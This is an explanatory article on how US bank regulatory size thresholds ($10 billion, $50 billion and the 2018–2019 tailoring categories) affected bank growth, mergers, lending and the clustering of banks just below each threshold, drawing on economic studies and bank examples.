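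The model also assigns every bank the same proportional cost, although banks with many debit-card customers lose much more than others. Suppose half the banks lose nothing by crossing $10 billion and the other half lose 1.5% of their profit. Banks in the second half shrink to stay below $10 billion if they would otherwise have up to $12 billion in assets. This removes about half the banks from the range between $10 billion and $12 billion, roughly as many as if every bank between $10 billion and $11 billion had shrunk. A researcher who assumed a single cost would therefore estimate it at 0.43% of profit, when the average is about 0.75%.

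On the other hand, the estimate is of the net cost, after subtracting any benefit the bank gets from complying. If investors trust a bank more because it publishes stress-test results, it may be able to borrow more cheaply. The paperwork would then cost more than 0.41%, but the bank would have less reason to avoid it.

Estimating regulatory costs from clustering doesn't always produce low numbers. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this general approach to American companies that stay small to avoid disclosure and governance rules for listed firms. They estimated that the rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value. A permanent cost of 0.41% of profit would reduce a bank's value by about 0.41%, so their estimate is about ten times as large, but it covers several sets of rules.

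### The gap between the estimate and lost card income

For a $10 billion bank earning 1.6% on its assets, the estimated cost of 0.41% of profit is about $0.66 million a year. That estimate is meant to include all the rules that take effect at the threshold, but many banks would lose far more from the card-fee cap alone. Old National, an Indiana bank, expected to lose $8 million to $12 million of card income a year, 12 to 18 times the estimate.

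The simplest explanation is that banks recover most of the lost income through higher account fees. At the 90% recovery rate that Kay and colleagues published, Old National's net loss would be about $1 million a year, which is close to the estimate. At the 30% rate in their earlier draft, the net loss would be $6 million to $8 million.

Differences between banks could also explain some of the gap. A bank whose customers make only 5 million card purchases a year would lose about $1 million before raising any fees. Banks that can't shrink probably explain less of the gap. Under Alvero's correction, the true cost would be $10 million a year only if about 95% of banks were unable to shrink.

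Old National's plans suggest that the model also undervalues growth. Its chief executive hoped that growing to $12 billion or $12.5 billion would make up for the lost card income. To do that, the extra $2 billion or so had to earn about $8 million to $12 million a year. In the model, a bank that prefers $12.5 billion earns only about $4 million more at that size than at $10 billion. He had mergers in mind, which can also save money by closing overlapping branches, and one bank's target is weak evidence. But if other banks saw growth the same way, the cluster at $10 billion reflects a cost of several million dollars a year.

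### Effects on competition and borrowers

The cost to banks is only part of the cost to the economy, because businesses may find it harder to borrow when banks limit their lending to stay below a threshold. Alvero and colleagues estimated the cost to the economy by simulating a banking industry with and without the Dodd-Frank thresholds. In the simulation, new banks can enter, existing ones grow or close, and the interest rate on loans adjusts until businesses want to borrow as much as banks want to lend.

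The table shows how the Act changed each group's share of all bank assets.

| Banks, by assets | Share without the Act | Relative change with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over $50 billion) | 87.0% | +0.02% |
| Medium ($10 billion to $50 billion) | 7.3% | −0.22% |
| Small (under $10 billion) | 5.7% | −0.06% |

Large banks gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules. Some medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the thresholds, and fewer small banks opened because a new bank might grow large enough to face the rules.

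The large banks' share rose by only about 0.02 percentage points in the simulation. In the actual data it rose from 79.1% before the Act to 82.9% afterwards, so if the simulation is right, nearly all of that increase had other causes.

The effects on borrowers were also small. Total lending fell by 0.065%, and the output of businesses that rely on bank loans fell by 0.02%. The value of banks fell by 0.22%, about 3% of the decline that followed the crisis. Other possible reasons for that decline include low interest rates and investors' lower expectations of future bailouts.

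These results assume that the 0.41% and 0.11% are correct, so if those are too low, the estimated effects on lending and competition are probably too low as well. The simulation also treats all borrowers as one typical business. A small company whose only local bank is staying at $9.9 billion could have real trouble getting a loan even if total lending barely changes. The simulation also leaves out lenders that aren't banks. Some borrowers could turn to them, which would soften the effect on businesses but move lending to firms that regulators watch less closely.

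## Finding out whether banks slowed growth or timed mergers

Between 2010 and mid-2017, 44 American banks passed $10 billion in assets, only five of them through their own growth. The table uses figures from Bank Director's *Blowing the Lid off of M&A*, which attributes the count to the investment bank Sandler O'Neill.

| How the bank passed $10 billion | Banks |
|---|---|
| One relatively large purchase | 17 |
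| Several smaller purchases | 13 |
| Selling itself to a larger bank | 9 |
| Its own growth | 5 |

These numbers suggest that the threshold led banks to cross it by merger more than it stopped them growing, but banks of this size often merge anyway. In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, Marsh and Jacobs (2026) calculated that mergers added 1.5 to 3 percentage points a year to the growth of mid-sized banks from 2010 to 2024, and those banks were already above $10 billion at the start. To find out what the threshold changed, a researcher has to compare banks near it with other banks, before and after the Act.

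### Slower deposits, then a purchase

Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, used difference-in-differences to compare banks near $10 billion in assets with banks further away. They studied slowing growth and buying other banks separately, because a bank is unlikely to do both at once. Their data end in December 2016.

After the Act, banks approaching the threshold grew more slowly, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. The banks they bought were larger and riskier than the targets of earlier deals. Leaving out the crisis years, or widening or narrowing the range of bank sizes, gave similar results.

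Banks also earned a lower return on assets while they stayed below the threshold. This is surprising because Ballew and colleagues found that these banks were holding back on securities, which usually earn less than loans, so holding fewer of them should raise the average return. The lower return also conflicts with the model behind the 0.41% cost estimate, in which a bank's margin rises when it shrinks.

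One possible explanation is that banks were already paying for compliance staff before they crossed the threshold. Another is that their growth slowed while their overheads stayed the same, and the researchers did find no sign that these banks had cut branches. If returns do fall while a bank waits, staying below the threshold costs more than the model assumes, so the clustering would imply a higher cost of regulation.

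The study's weakest point is its precision. When Ballew and colleagues added bank fixed effects, which give each bank its own baseline so that only changes within a bank count, the estimates hardly changed, but the margins of error grew and the results were no longer statistically significant. Many banks were in the sample only before the Act or only after it, so they provide little evidence of how any one bank changed. The loss of significance looks more like a shortage of data than a refutation, but it means the results depend on comparing different banks in the two periods.

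### Slower growth and more mergers at the same banks

Two other papers seem to contradict each other about the same banks. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly. Bindal, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2020) studied mergers in *Bank regulatory size thresholds, merger and acquisition behavior, and small business lending*. Ballew and colleagues summarise that paper as concluding that thresholds can encourage banks below them to grow.

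A bank can both slow its growth to stay below a threshold and time a merger to cross it. Suppose a bank with $9 billion in assets would normally grow by 6% a year, reaching about $11.4 billion after four years. Because of the $10 billion threshold, it grows by only 2% a year for three years and reaches $9.55 billion. In the fourth year it buys a bank with $3 billion in assets and ends with $12.55 billion. A researcher who looked only at the first three years would find that the threshold slowed the bank's growth. Over all four years, the bank grew by an average of 8.7% a year, faster than the 6% expected without the threshold.

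An earlier version of the merger research found that banks below $10 billion became more likely to buy other banks, while those below $50 billion became less likely to. The researchers suggested that the benefits of growth outweighed the extra regulation at $10 billion but not at $50 billion. Gelinas (2017) describes this version in *Reforming Obama-Era Financial Regulation*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

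The evidence at $50 billion is thin. Ballew and colleagues found only 25 acquisitions by banks around that size in their sample period, and four by banks around $250 billion, so they didn't attempt the analysis at either threshold. With so few deals, two or three falling through for unrelated reasons could noticeably change the results.

Bindal and colleagues also pointed out a problem with measuring how regulation affects banks above a threshold. Researchers often use banks just below the threshold as an unaffected comparison group, but those banks may be changing their behavior to avoid crossing it. Suppose the rules cut annual growth by 2 percentage points above the threshold, and avoidance cuts it by 1 point just below. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 1 point, half the true figure.

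### Loans or securities

A business that borrows from a bank with $9.8 billion in assets is affected only if the bank cuts back on lending. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the thresholds grew their total loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues found that the banks limited their securities holdings instead, with no clear change in lending. The table compares their evidence.

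| | Bouwman and colleagues | Ballew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in lending | Slower | No clear change |
| Small-business loans | Not tested separately | No clear change in new loans |
| Interest rates | Higher on syndicated loans | No clear change in average loan income or in rates on small construction loans |

Some of the disagreement about interest rates may come from the type of loan. Several banks make a syndicated loan together, usually to a large company, so its interest rate is a poor guide to what a local builder pays. A bank might charge a large company more without changing its small customers' rates.

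The average income a bank earns on its loans is also slow to reflect changes in its rates, because it includes loans made years earlier. If a bank raises the rate on new loans by half a percentage point and replaces a fifth of its loans each year, its average rate rises by only a tenth of a point in the first year. Ballew and colleagues' figures on construction loans avoid this problem because they are the rates banks were offering at the time.

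The comparison group also matters. According to Ballew and colleagues, the rival study's banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets increased lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones. A $7 billion bank growing by 5% a year needs more than seven years to reach $10 billion, so it has little reason to turn borrowers away yet. If lending was slower across this whole range, something other than the threshold may have contributed.

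One of Bouwman and colleagues' results does support their view that lending suffered. They found slower growth in risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to set capital requirements. This measure counts most business loans in full and US government bonds as zero. If a bank with $7 billion in business loans and $2 billion in government bonds sold $300 million of the bonds, its risk-weighted assets would not change, whereas cutting $300 million of loans would reduce them by about 4%. Selling only the safest securities therefore would not easily explain the slower growth.

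A bank that has to limit its total assets will normally give up the least profitable ones first. First Midwest, the Illinois bank that was waiting below $10 billion in 2014, planned to do this. Its loans equaled 85.6% of its deposits, and its chief executive told Banking Exchange that the bank could raise that to between 90% and 95% by moving money from securities into loans. For a bank with $8 billion in deposits, that would add $350 million to $750 million of lending without increasing total assets.

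This only works while a bank has securities to spare, so a researcher might settle the dispute by comparing banks near $10 billion that hold many securities with those that hold few. If only the banks with few securities cut lending, both teams would be partly right. A researcher could also follow companies that borrow from two banks, one near the threshold and one far from it. If a company's loan from the bank near the threshold grew more slowly, weak demand from the company couldn't explain the difference.

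The higher rates also have more than one possible cause. Gelinas explains that a bank may charge more because each new loan brings it closer to costly regulation. The researchers also considered that banks below the thresholds might be making riskier loans, or lending where borrowers have few alternatives. Comparing loans made to the same company would help rule out these other two explanations too.

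### What small businesses pay above the threshold

Borrowers might also pay more once their bank has crossed a threshold. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, studied this using loans from the federal 7(a) program, under which the Small Business Administration guarantees part of a bank's loan to a small firm. Dhasmana measured each loan's interest rate relative to the prime rate, the benchmark for business lending.

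Dhasmana estimated how much rates jumped at $10 billion in assets, first for 2006 to 2009, before the Act, and then for the years from 2012. In the main estimate, banks just above $10 billion charged about 0.4 percentage points less than banks just below it before the Act and about 0.46 points more afterwards, a change of 0.86 points. The table shows how the estimate varies with the banks included.

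| Banks included | Rise in loan rates at $10 billion |
|---|---|
| About $6 billion to $16.5 billion | 0.86 points |
| The same, adjusting for banks' capital, funding and bad loans | 0.83 points |
| About $5 billion to $19 billion, with the same adjustments | 0.6 points |
| The same, without banks within about 5% of $10 billion | 0.5 points |

All four estimates are statistically significant. The median loan was about $88,000, so the borrower would pay roughly $440 to $750 more in the first year.

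The cost of regulation can't easily explain an increase this large. The earlier example bank, with 50 million card purchases a year, faced total costs of $13.5 million when it crossed the threshold. Spread evenly over $7 billion of loans, that comes to 0.19 percentage points. Most compliance costs also stay the same when the bank makes one more loan, so a bank with strong competitors would struggle to recover them by charging more. It might be able to charge more to small firms that can't easily borrow elsewhere.

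The strongest reason for doubt comes from Dhasmana's placebo tests at smaller sizes. The estimated rise was 1.0 point at $6 billion and almost 0.8 points at both $7 billion and $8 billion. These estimates are about as large as the one at $10 billion but less precise. Dhasmana treats them as reassuring because none is statistically significant. The $6 billion test covers banks with up to $9.9 billion in assets, so none had crossed the real threshold. Rates may have risen with bank size after the Act for some other reason.

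The estimated increase was larger at banks that do less business lending (0.86 points) than at banks that do more (0.2 points), although Dhasmana writes that it was concentrated in the second group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Loans above the threshold appeared slightly smaller and shorter, but neither change was statistically significant. The working paper is a reason to investigate small-business rates further, but it is weak evidence that the threshold raised them.

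Borrowers can also lose out when banks avoid other laws. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks that avoid stricter oversight under the Act reject more applicants in those areas, and other banks don't make up the difference.

### Why a bank jumps well past the threshold

Banks that decide to cross the $10 billion threshold often aim to grow far beyond it. Allison Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that an acquisition gives them more assets over which to spread the fixed costs of crossing. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018) reported in an earlier policy brief, *Bright Lines*, that banks approaching $10 billion after the Act were more likely to buy another bank, chose bigger ones and paid more for them.

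Spreading a cost over more assets doesn't reduce the total, though. The buyer needs extra profit to cover it, and it normally has to pay for the profit the other bank already makes. The extra profit therefore comes mostly from savings from combining the two banks, such as closing overlapping branches or running one computer system instead of two.

Suppose the example bank has just under $10 billion in assets and is considering buying two banks, one with $650 million in assets and one with $4 billion. Each target's annual running costs are 2.5% of its assets, and the buyer can cut those costs by a quarter. But each target would lose card income, because the fee cap would apply to its customers too.

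| Yearly effect | Buying the $650 million bank | Buying the $4 billion bank |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on running costs | +$4.1 million | +$25 million |
| Cost of the buyer crossing $10 billion | −$13.5 million | −$13.5 million |
| Target's lost card income | −$0.7 million | −$4.2 million |
| Total | −$10.1 million | +$7.3 million |

The bank would lose from the smaller purchase and gain from the larger one. If the seller knows this, it can ask for a share of the $7.3 million, but it can't make the buyer pay more than the deal is worth. The threshold alone therefore doesn't explain why buyers paid more. They may have been competing for a limited number of suitable banks, or the bigger targets may have offered larger savings.

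A bank that grows past $10 billion without a merger has to wait before the growth raises its profit. The example bank breaks even at $11.35 billion. At 5% growth a year, it would take about two and a half years to get there, and until then it would earn more by staying at $10 billion.

Some banks say that crossing a threshold made them want to make more acquisitions. United Community Banks of Georgia passed $10 billion in 2016 by buying Tidelands Bancshares. Its chief executive, Jimmy Tallent, told Bank Director that compliance and lost card fees were costing the bank about $3 million a quarter, which made him more interested in acquisitions. He added that the bank would feel less need to buy other banks if the threshold were higher.

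His reasoning is only partly convincing, because a bank that has crossed the threshold has to pay its fixed compliance costs whether or not it buys another bank. After crossing, however, its next purchase no longer triggers those costs. A bank may therefore put off several deals it would have made anyway, then make them in quick succession once it has crossed.

### Peoples Bancorp's two purchases

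Peoples Bancorp, an Ohio bank, had $9.7 billion in assets at the end of September 2026. In April it agreed to buy Citizens National, which had about $650 million, and the Federal Reserve Board (2026) approved the merger on 25 September. Together the two banks would have had about $10.35 billion, enough to make Peoples subject to the rules that start at $10 billion.

Five days after the approval, Peoples Bancorp (2026) announced that it would also buy Capital Bancorp of Maryland. *Ohio bank makes deal to blow past $10 billion-asset mark* (Reosti, 2026) reported that Peoples had been hovering just below the threshold and that the deal would take it to $14 billion. The two purchases are much like those in the table. The Citizens deal alone would have left Peoples slightly above the threshold, with little extra profit to cover the cost.

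Peoples closed the smaller deal, its purchase of Citizens, on 30 October, according to secwatch.observer's *Peoples Bancorp closes Citizens National acquisition* (2026). It would therefore have to shed about $350 million in assets by 31 December to keep its full card fees after June 2027. If it did so, and the Capital purchase closed in the new year, the cap on those fees would not apply until July 2028. Its year-end accounts should show whether it tried.

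### New York Community Bancorp at $49 billion

New York Community Bancorp kept its assets around $49 billion for several years while it looked for a purchase large enough to justify passing $50 billion. According to Bank Director, the bank estimated in 2016 that crossing would cost $26 million, or 5 cents a share. That is about 30 times the cost implied by the clustering for a bank of that size. The bank had a reason to choose a high figure because it wanted Congress to raise the threshold, but it had also given up years of growth to stay below it.

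New York Community Bancorp planned to cross the $50 billion threshold by buying Astoria Financial, which had $15 billion in assets, to form a bank with about $64 billion. The deal failed, partly because regulators were worried about how much New York Community had lent against commercial property. The liquidity rules for banks above $50 billion were another obstacle, because they might have forced the bank to cut its dividend.

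An opinion article in The Hill noted that two banks had $49 billion in assets at the end of 2016 and that the next larger bank had $63 billion. It attributed the gap to banks avoiding the $50 billion threshold. New York Community was one of the two, and its account supports this explanation in its own case. But gaps of that size are common among large banks because there are so few of them.

In 2017 New York Community's finance director said the bank would be "very active on growing our balance sheet" if the threshold rose to $250 billion. Congress raised it the next year, but the bank didn't make its next big purchase, Flagstar, until December 2022. Three months later it passed $100 billion by buying a large part of the failed Signature Bank's assets. The long gap between the threshold change and the Flagstar purchase suggests that the $50 billion threshold was not the only thing holding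 the bank back.

### Growth prevented, delayed or redirected

Few banks that approached $10 billion seem to have stayed below it permanently. Ballew and colleagues counted 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, and only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Some of the other 90 may have sold themselves to larger banks instead of crossing on their own. Sandler O'Neill counted nine banks that did this.

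The figure is also hard to reconcile with the cluster of about 23 companies that Hou and Warusawitharana found between $8 billion and $10 billion from 2015 to 2017. If both counts are right, either nearly all of those companies had only recently reached $8 billion, or the two teams included different kinds of companies.

Evidence over a longer period also suggests delay. Marsh and Jacobs looked at banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and survived to the end of 2024, and found that 61 had crossed that threshold by then. The table shows the median yearly growth of each group, with and without mergers.

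| Banks below $10 billion in 2010 | All growth | Growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion in 2024 | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Between $10 billion and $50 billion in 2024 (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion in 2024 (4 banks) | 17% | About 7% |

The 57 banks grew only slightly faster on their own than the banks that stayed small. Mergers account for almost all of the difference in total growth. This fits the idea that the threshold led banks to grow through mergers instead, but it is weak evidence of avoidance because most of the banks that stayed small were nowhere near $10 billion. Inflation also pushed some banks over the threshold by increasing the dollar value of their loans and deposits.

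How long the delay lasts depends partly on what banks expect from Congress and regulators. A bank that expects relief within a year or two has an extra reason to wait. In mid-2017, when politicians were discussing higher thresholds, about a dozen banks with a history of acquisitions had between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets. In 2023, when banks expected stricter rules, they also became more cautious about approaching the thresholds, according to Seay and Mangulabnan (2023).

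At $10 billion, most banks appear to have delayed crossing the threshold and then crossed through a merger, while a few stayed below it for much longer. At $50 billion, there are too few cases to tell whether banks had stopped growing or were waiting for the right deal, and Congress raised the threshold before most of them had to decide whether to cross.

Delaying growth still hurts borrowers, and a later merger doesn't undo that. In the earlier example, the bank that slowed its growth for three years had about $1.2 billion less in assets than it would otherwise have had. Buying a $3 billion bank made it larger than it would have been without the threshold, but the loans it bought already existed. The banking system was still $1.2 billion smaller, unless other lenders had served the customers the bank turned away.

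## Raising the threshold in 2018 and what banks did next

If banks were limiting their growth because of the rules, they should have behaved differently once the rules changed. The U.S. Congress changed many of them in May 2018 through the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, which removed most of the duties that began at $50 billion in assets and two of those that began at $10 billion. The Fed then set new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Economists could check whether the clusters of banks shrank where duties had been removed and whether new ones formed below the new thresholds.

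### What the 2018 Act changed

| Duty | Started at | Starts at since the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced prudential standards in general | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Fed so decides |
| Fed-run stress test | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Company-run stress test | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Risk committee | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Fees for the Fed's supervision | $50 billion | $100 billion |
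| Debit-card fee cap | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Consumer supervision | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The Fed may apply any standard in section 165 to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, either individually or as a group. It must first conclude that the standard would protect financial stability or the companies' soundness, and it must consider their riskiness and complexity as well as their size. This discretion doesn't extend to most of the emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*. Global systemically important banks stay under the full rules whatever their size, so State Street, with $236 billion in assets, remained subject to them.

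As Labonte and Perkins note, banks with at least $50 billion in assets still need a chief risk officer, and the requirement to have a risk committee now starts at that size too.

In 2018, Congress removed the stress test and risk committee requirements at $10 billion, but it also created new privileges that a bank loses by crossing that line. Besides the exemption from the Volcker Rule, banks below the line got an easier way to comply with the mortgage rules on loans they keep. Some no longer had to set up escrow accounts, which collect a borrower's tax and insurance payments. A bank with plenty of capital could also choose to meet one simple capital ratio instead of several complicated ones. The burden of crossing $10 billion therefore fell by less than the list of abolished requirements suggests.

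Holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets got their relief immediately. Larger ones had to wait 18 months, until November 2019, unless the Fed exempted them sooner.

### The arguments over the Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*, from June 2018, reports that changing the $50 billion threshold had wide support, including from prominent regulators, but that there was no agreement on what should replace it. Its list of the affected companies shows where the disagreement lay. The table totals the assets of these companies, which include the American subsidiaries of foreign banks, as of September 2017.

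| Size | Companies | Combined assets | Enhanced standards under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | 4 | $0.3 trillion | Mostly gone |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | 20 | $3.1 trillion | Largely up to the Fed |
| Over $250 billion, or globally important | 13 | $12.9 trillion | Still automatic |

The four companies in the first row held only about 2% of the total assets, so exempting them was a small change. One of them, BBVA Compass, belonged to a large Spanish bank, and the Act left the Fed to decide how far to relax the rules for foreign banks. SVB Financial Group, which owned Silicon Valley Bank, had passed $50 billion so recently that the Act exempted it before the standards began to apply to it. The 20 companies in the middle held almost a fifth of the assets, so they mattered much more.

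Supporters of the Act argued that regional banks have more in common with community banks than with Wall Street firms. Since fixed compliance costs weigh most on the smallest covered banks, exempting those banks could save a lot of money without adding much risk to the financial system.

This argument depends on regulators knowing which banks are dangerous. The rules had benefits besides preventing a crisis, since a bank failure can cost the FDIC's insurance fund money even if no other bank is affected. A shorter list of regulated banks also looks more like a list of banks the government would rescue, which is what worried the Senate committee in 2010.

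The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected these changes to add $114 million to the federal deficit over ten years. Part of this was lost fees, and the rest came from a slightly higher chance that a large bank would fail. Even a very expensive failure adds little to such an estimate if the Act makes it only slightly more likely. For example, if the Act raised the chance of a $10 billion loss to the insurance fund by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $100 million. The estimate covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out what a failure would cost borrowers or other banks.

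### The four categories of the tailoring rule

In October 2019 the Fed decided how to regulate the middle group. Its tailoring rule, *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), sorts companies with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories and puts each company in the strictest category whose test it meets. The numbers of companies are for late 2020 and come from Labonte and Perkins.

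| Category | What puts a company in it | Fed's stress test | Company's own stress test | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Being an American global systemically important bank | Every year | Every year | 8 |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year | 1 |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Every two years | 12 |
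| IV | $100 billion in assets | Every two years | None | 15 |

The indicators other than size each stand for a different way a bank can get into trouble or spread it:

- Cross-border activity is what the company owes to and is owed by people and firms abroad.
- Nonbank assets sit in subsidiaries that aren't banks, such as securities dealers, which may face fewer rules of their own.
- Short-term wholesale funding is mostly money from professional lenders that falls due within a year. They tend to leave faster than insured depositors do.
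- Off-balance-sheet exposure includes promises to lend. Businesses often draw on these in a crisis, when the bank can least afford it.

The Fed chose $75 billion as the threshold for each indicator because it equals between 30% and 75% of the assets of a company with $100 billion to $250 billion. A company that reaches it is therefore heavily committed to the activity being measured. Reaching the threshold on one indicator is enough, so a company can skip a category. Northern Trust, the only company in Category II, had around $150 billion in assets and was there because of its business abroad. One commenter proposed using a weighted average of the indicators instead, but the Fed replied that a high level of any one of them was a reason for stricter rules.

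Other commenters thought size still counted for too much. The Fed defended its use of size partly by noting that banks' trading assets, a rough measure of complexity, had a correlation of over 90% with their total assets between 2005 and 2018. But a few very large banks with large trading operations can produce such a correlation almost by themselves, so it is weak evidence that a $110 billion bank is more complex than a $90 billion one.

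Another commenter checked the indicators against SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a steep fall in the stock market. Only cross-border activity and short-term wholesale funding were positively correlated with it. The Fed answered that SRISK doesn't measure how likely a crisis is or directly measure how closely banks are connected. Those are fair objections to relying on SRISK alone, but they aren't evidence that the other indicators work.

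Commenters disagreed about the legal basis for Category IV. Some said the 2018 Act did not let the Fed regulate a company below $250 billion for its size alone, while others said it did not require the Fed to relax any rules for companies above $100 billion. The Fed kept the category but made its rules lighter. The vote was 4 to 1, according to *Federal Reserve Open Meeting on Tailoring and Resolution Planning* (2019), a summary by SIFMA, a securities-industry group. Governor Lael Brainard voted against because she saw little benefit to justify the added risk to financial stability, according to Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations*.

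The Federal Reserve (2019) estimated that the changes would lower required capital by 0.6% and required liquid assets by 2% across all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. These averages include the largest banks, whose requirements did not fall, so the reduction for the other banks was bigger.

The extra indicators also gave banks new measures to adjust. A company with $150 billion in assets and $77 billion in off-balance-sheet exposure could move from Category III to Category IV by offering businesses fewer credit lines until the exposure fell below $75 billion. Its total assets would stay the same, so a study of bank sizes would miss the change. Some commenters warned the Fed that the indicator would discourage credit lines, and supporters of a size test argued that size is harder to adjust briefly at the end of a quarter. The measure of short-term funding is less vulnerable to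 brief adjustments because it is a 12-month average.

### Whether the clusters moved

Two studies cover the period after the change. Alvero and colleagues repeated their estimate of regulatory costs with reports from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, compared bank sizes before and after the tailoring rule, using data from 2016 to 2023. The table compares the studies' findings with what we would expect if banks were avoiding the duties.

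| Threshold | What happened to the duties | Expected clustering | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Some went, the card-fee cap and consumer supervision stayed | Less | Estimated cost of crossing roughly halved |
| $50 billion | Most went | Very little | Estimated cost almost disappeared, and fewer banks clustered below |
| $100 billion | Stress tests and liquidity rules now start here | More | A new cluster below |
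| $250 billion | Some were added, others went | Unclear | Slightly more clustering |

The results at $10 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion are all in the expected direction, but each is weaker than it looks in the table. At $10 billion, the estimated cost fell from 0.405% of a bank's annual profit to 0.219%. For a $10 billion bank that earns 1.6% on its assets, that is a drop from about $650,000 a year to $350,000. The standard error of the new estimate is 0.095 percentage points. If the true cost had not changed, a difference this large would still occur about one time in nine.

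Taken at face value, the fall suggests that the stress test and the risk committee made up almost half of the cost banks were avoiding by staying below $10 billion. The original clustering could not separate these duties from the others. The split is rough, because new privileges for smaller banks raised the cost of crossing at the same time, so the abolished duties may have cost more than the fall implies. Banks also need time to grow, so one that had planned to stay at $9.8 billion could easily still have been there a year after the Act, which would make the remaining cost look too high.

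The estimated cost of the $50 billion threshold appears to fall more sharply, from 0.106% of profit to 0.003%, but the new figure is less precise than its standard error of 0.012 percentage points suggests. The researchers estimate the cost from the size of the marginal bank, which they put at $52.4 billion before the Act and $50.1 billion after it. The standard error of the later size is $3.7 billion, so no change in size at all would be well within the range of chance. The standard error of the cost is small because the cost depends on the square of the gap between the marginal bank and the threshold, and squaring a number close to zero hides most of its uncertainty.

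The researchers had to work with what they described as one year of data, and they had to carry over two other features of the model from the earlier period, including how much bank sizes vary by chance. When they put the lower costs into their simulation of the banking industry, about half of the lending lost to Dodd-Frank came back, leaving lending 0.032% below its level without the Act instead of 0.065%. This result follows from the lower cost estimates, so it isn't separate evidence that lending recovered.

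Using four years of data from after the tailoring rule took effect, Siedlarek and Wang found that the cluster of banks below $50 billion was smaller and that banks grew past that size about twice as often as before. They probably understate the change, because they treat the $50 billion threshold as being in force until the tailoring rule, although Congress had already lifted most of its duties for banks below $100 billion in May 2018. If their "before" period runs from the start of 2016 to the end of 2019, seven of its 16 quarterly reports came after Congress acted. Splitting the data at mid-2018 would give a cleaner test.

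The doubling needs some care too. Siedlarek and Wang point to two things that would have pushed banks over any dollar threshold after 2020. Government payments during the pandemic flowed into bank accounts, and inflation raised the dollar value of assets generally. They contrast the increase at $50 billion with the higher thresholds, where they saw no notable change in how often banks crossed. These are their counts:

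| Threshold | Banks crossing upwards before the tailoring rule | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4 | 5 |
| $250 billion | 2 | 4 |

Crossings of $250 billion doubled as well, so the contrast depends mostly on $100 billion, and even that could be misleading with so few banks. If the underlying rate at $100 billion had doubled, so that we should have expected eight crossings, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer. One of the five was probably New York Community Bancorp, whose purchase of Signature Bank's assets was hardly an ordinary decision to grow. The new thresholds didn't stop banks from growing altogether, but we can't tell from these counts whether some banks were delaying.

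Before the tailoring rule, banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly across that range. Afterwards, many more of the observations were around $90 billion, forming a new cluster below $100 billion. A preference for round numbers can't explain this change, because it would have produced the same cluster in 2017.

The pandemic might explain the cluster, though. Comerica had $72 billion in assets in September 2017 and would have reached $90 billion by growing 25%. Zions, with $66 billion, would have had to grow about 36%. If a surge in deposits pushed two or three banks of that size into the low $90 billions, they would form a cluster there without trying to avoid the threshold, and each would be counted again every quarter. Siedlarek and Wang did not repeat the test at a size where no new requirements begin, such as $75 billion, which would have helped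 distinguish the two explanations. Following individual banks would help more, because a bank that was turning away deposits or selling securities at $95 billion was probably avoiding the threshold, while one that was still advertising for deposits probably wasn't.

At $250 billion the prediction is uncertain. Banks that cross it now take the Fed's stress test every year instead of every other year and face tighter liquidity rules. But the most complicated method of calculating capital, which used to start at $250 billion, now applies only to Categories I and II. Siedlarek and Wang suggest that the cluster is weaker at $250 billion because crossing mostly tightens requirements a bank already has, while a bank crossing $100 billion faces stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time. Crossing $250 billion also lets the Fed require an extra layer of capital when risks are building up,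 but this has put little burden on banks because the Fed has never required it.

Together, these comparisons make a reasonable case that the clustering changed with the duties, though none would be convincing alone. Clustering shrank at the two thresholds where Congress removed duties and appeared at the one where the Fed introduced them. The pandemic could have produced part of this pattern, but Alvero and colleagues' data end in 2019 and already show signs of weaker clustering at $10 billion and $50 billion.

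Smaller steps still produced some clustering, and it isn't obvious how much a regulator gains by using them. In the model behind the cost estimates, a threshold that costs banks 0.4% of profit holds back those that would otherwise be up to about 9% larger. If the same duties were split across four thresholds that cost 0.1% each, each threshold would hold back banks that would otherwise be up to about 4.5% larger. If banks are equally common near every threshold, twice as many would hold back in total, each by half as much on average. The total growth given up would therefore be the same, although the banks would lose less profit.

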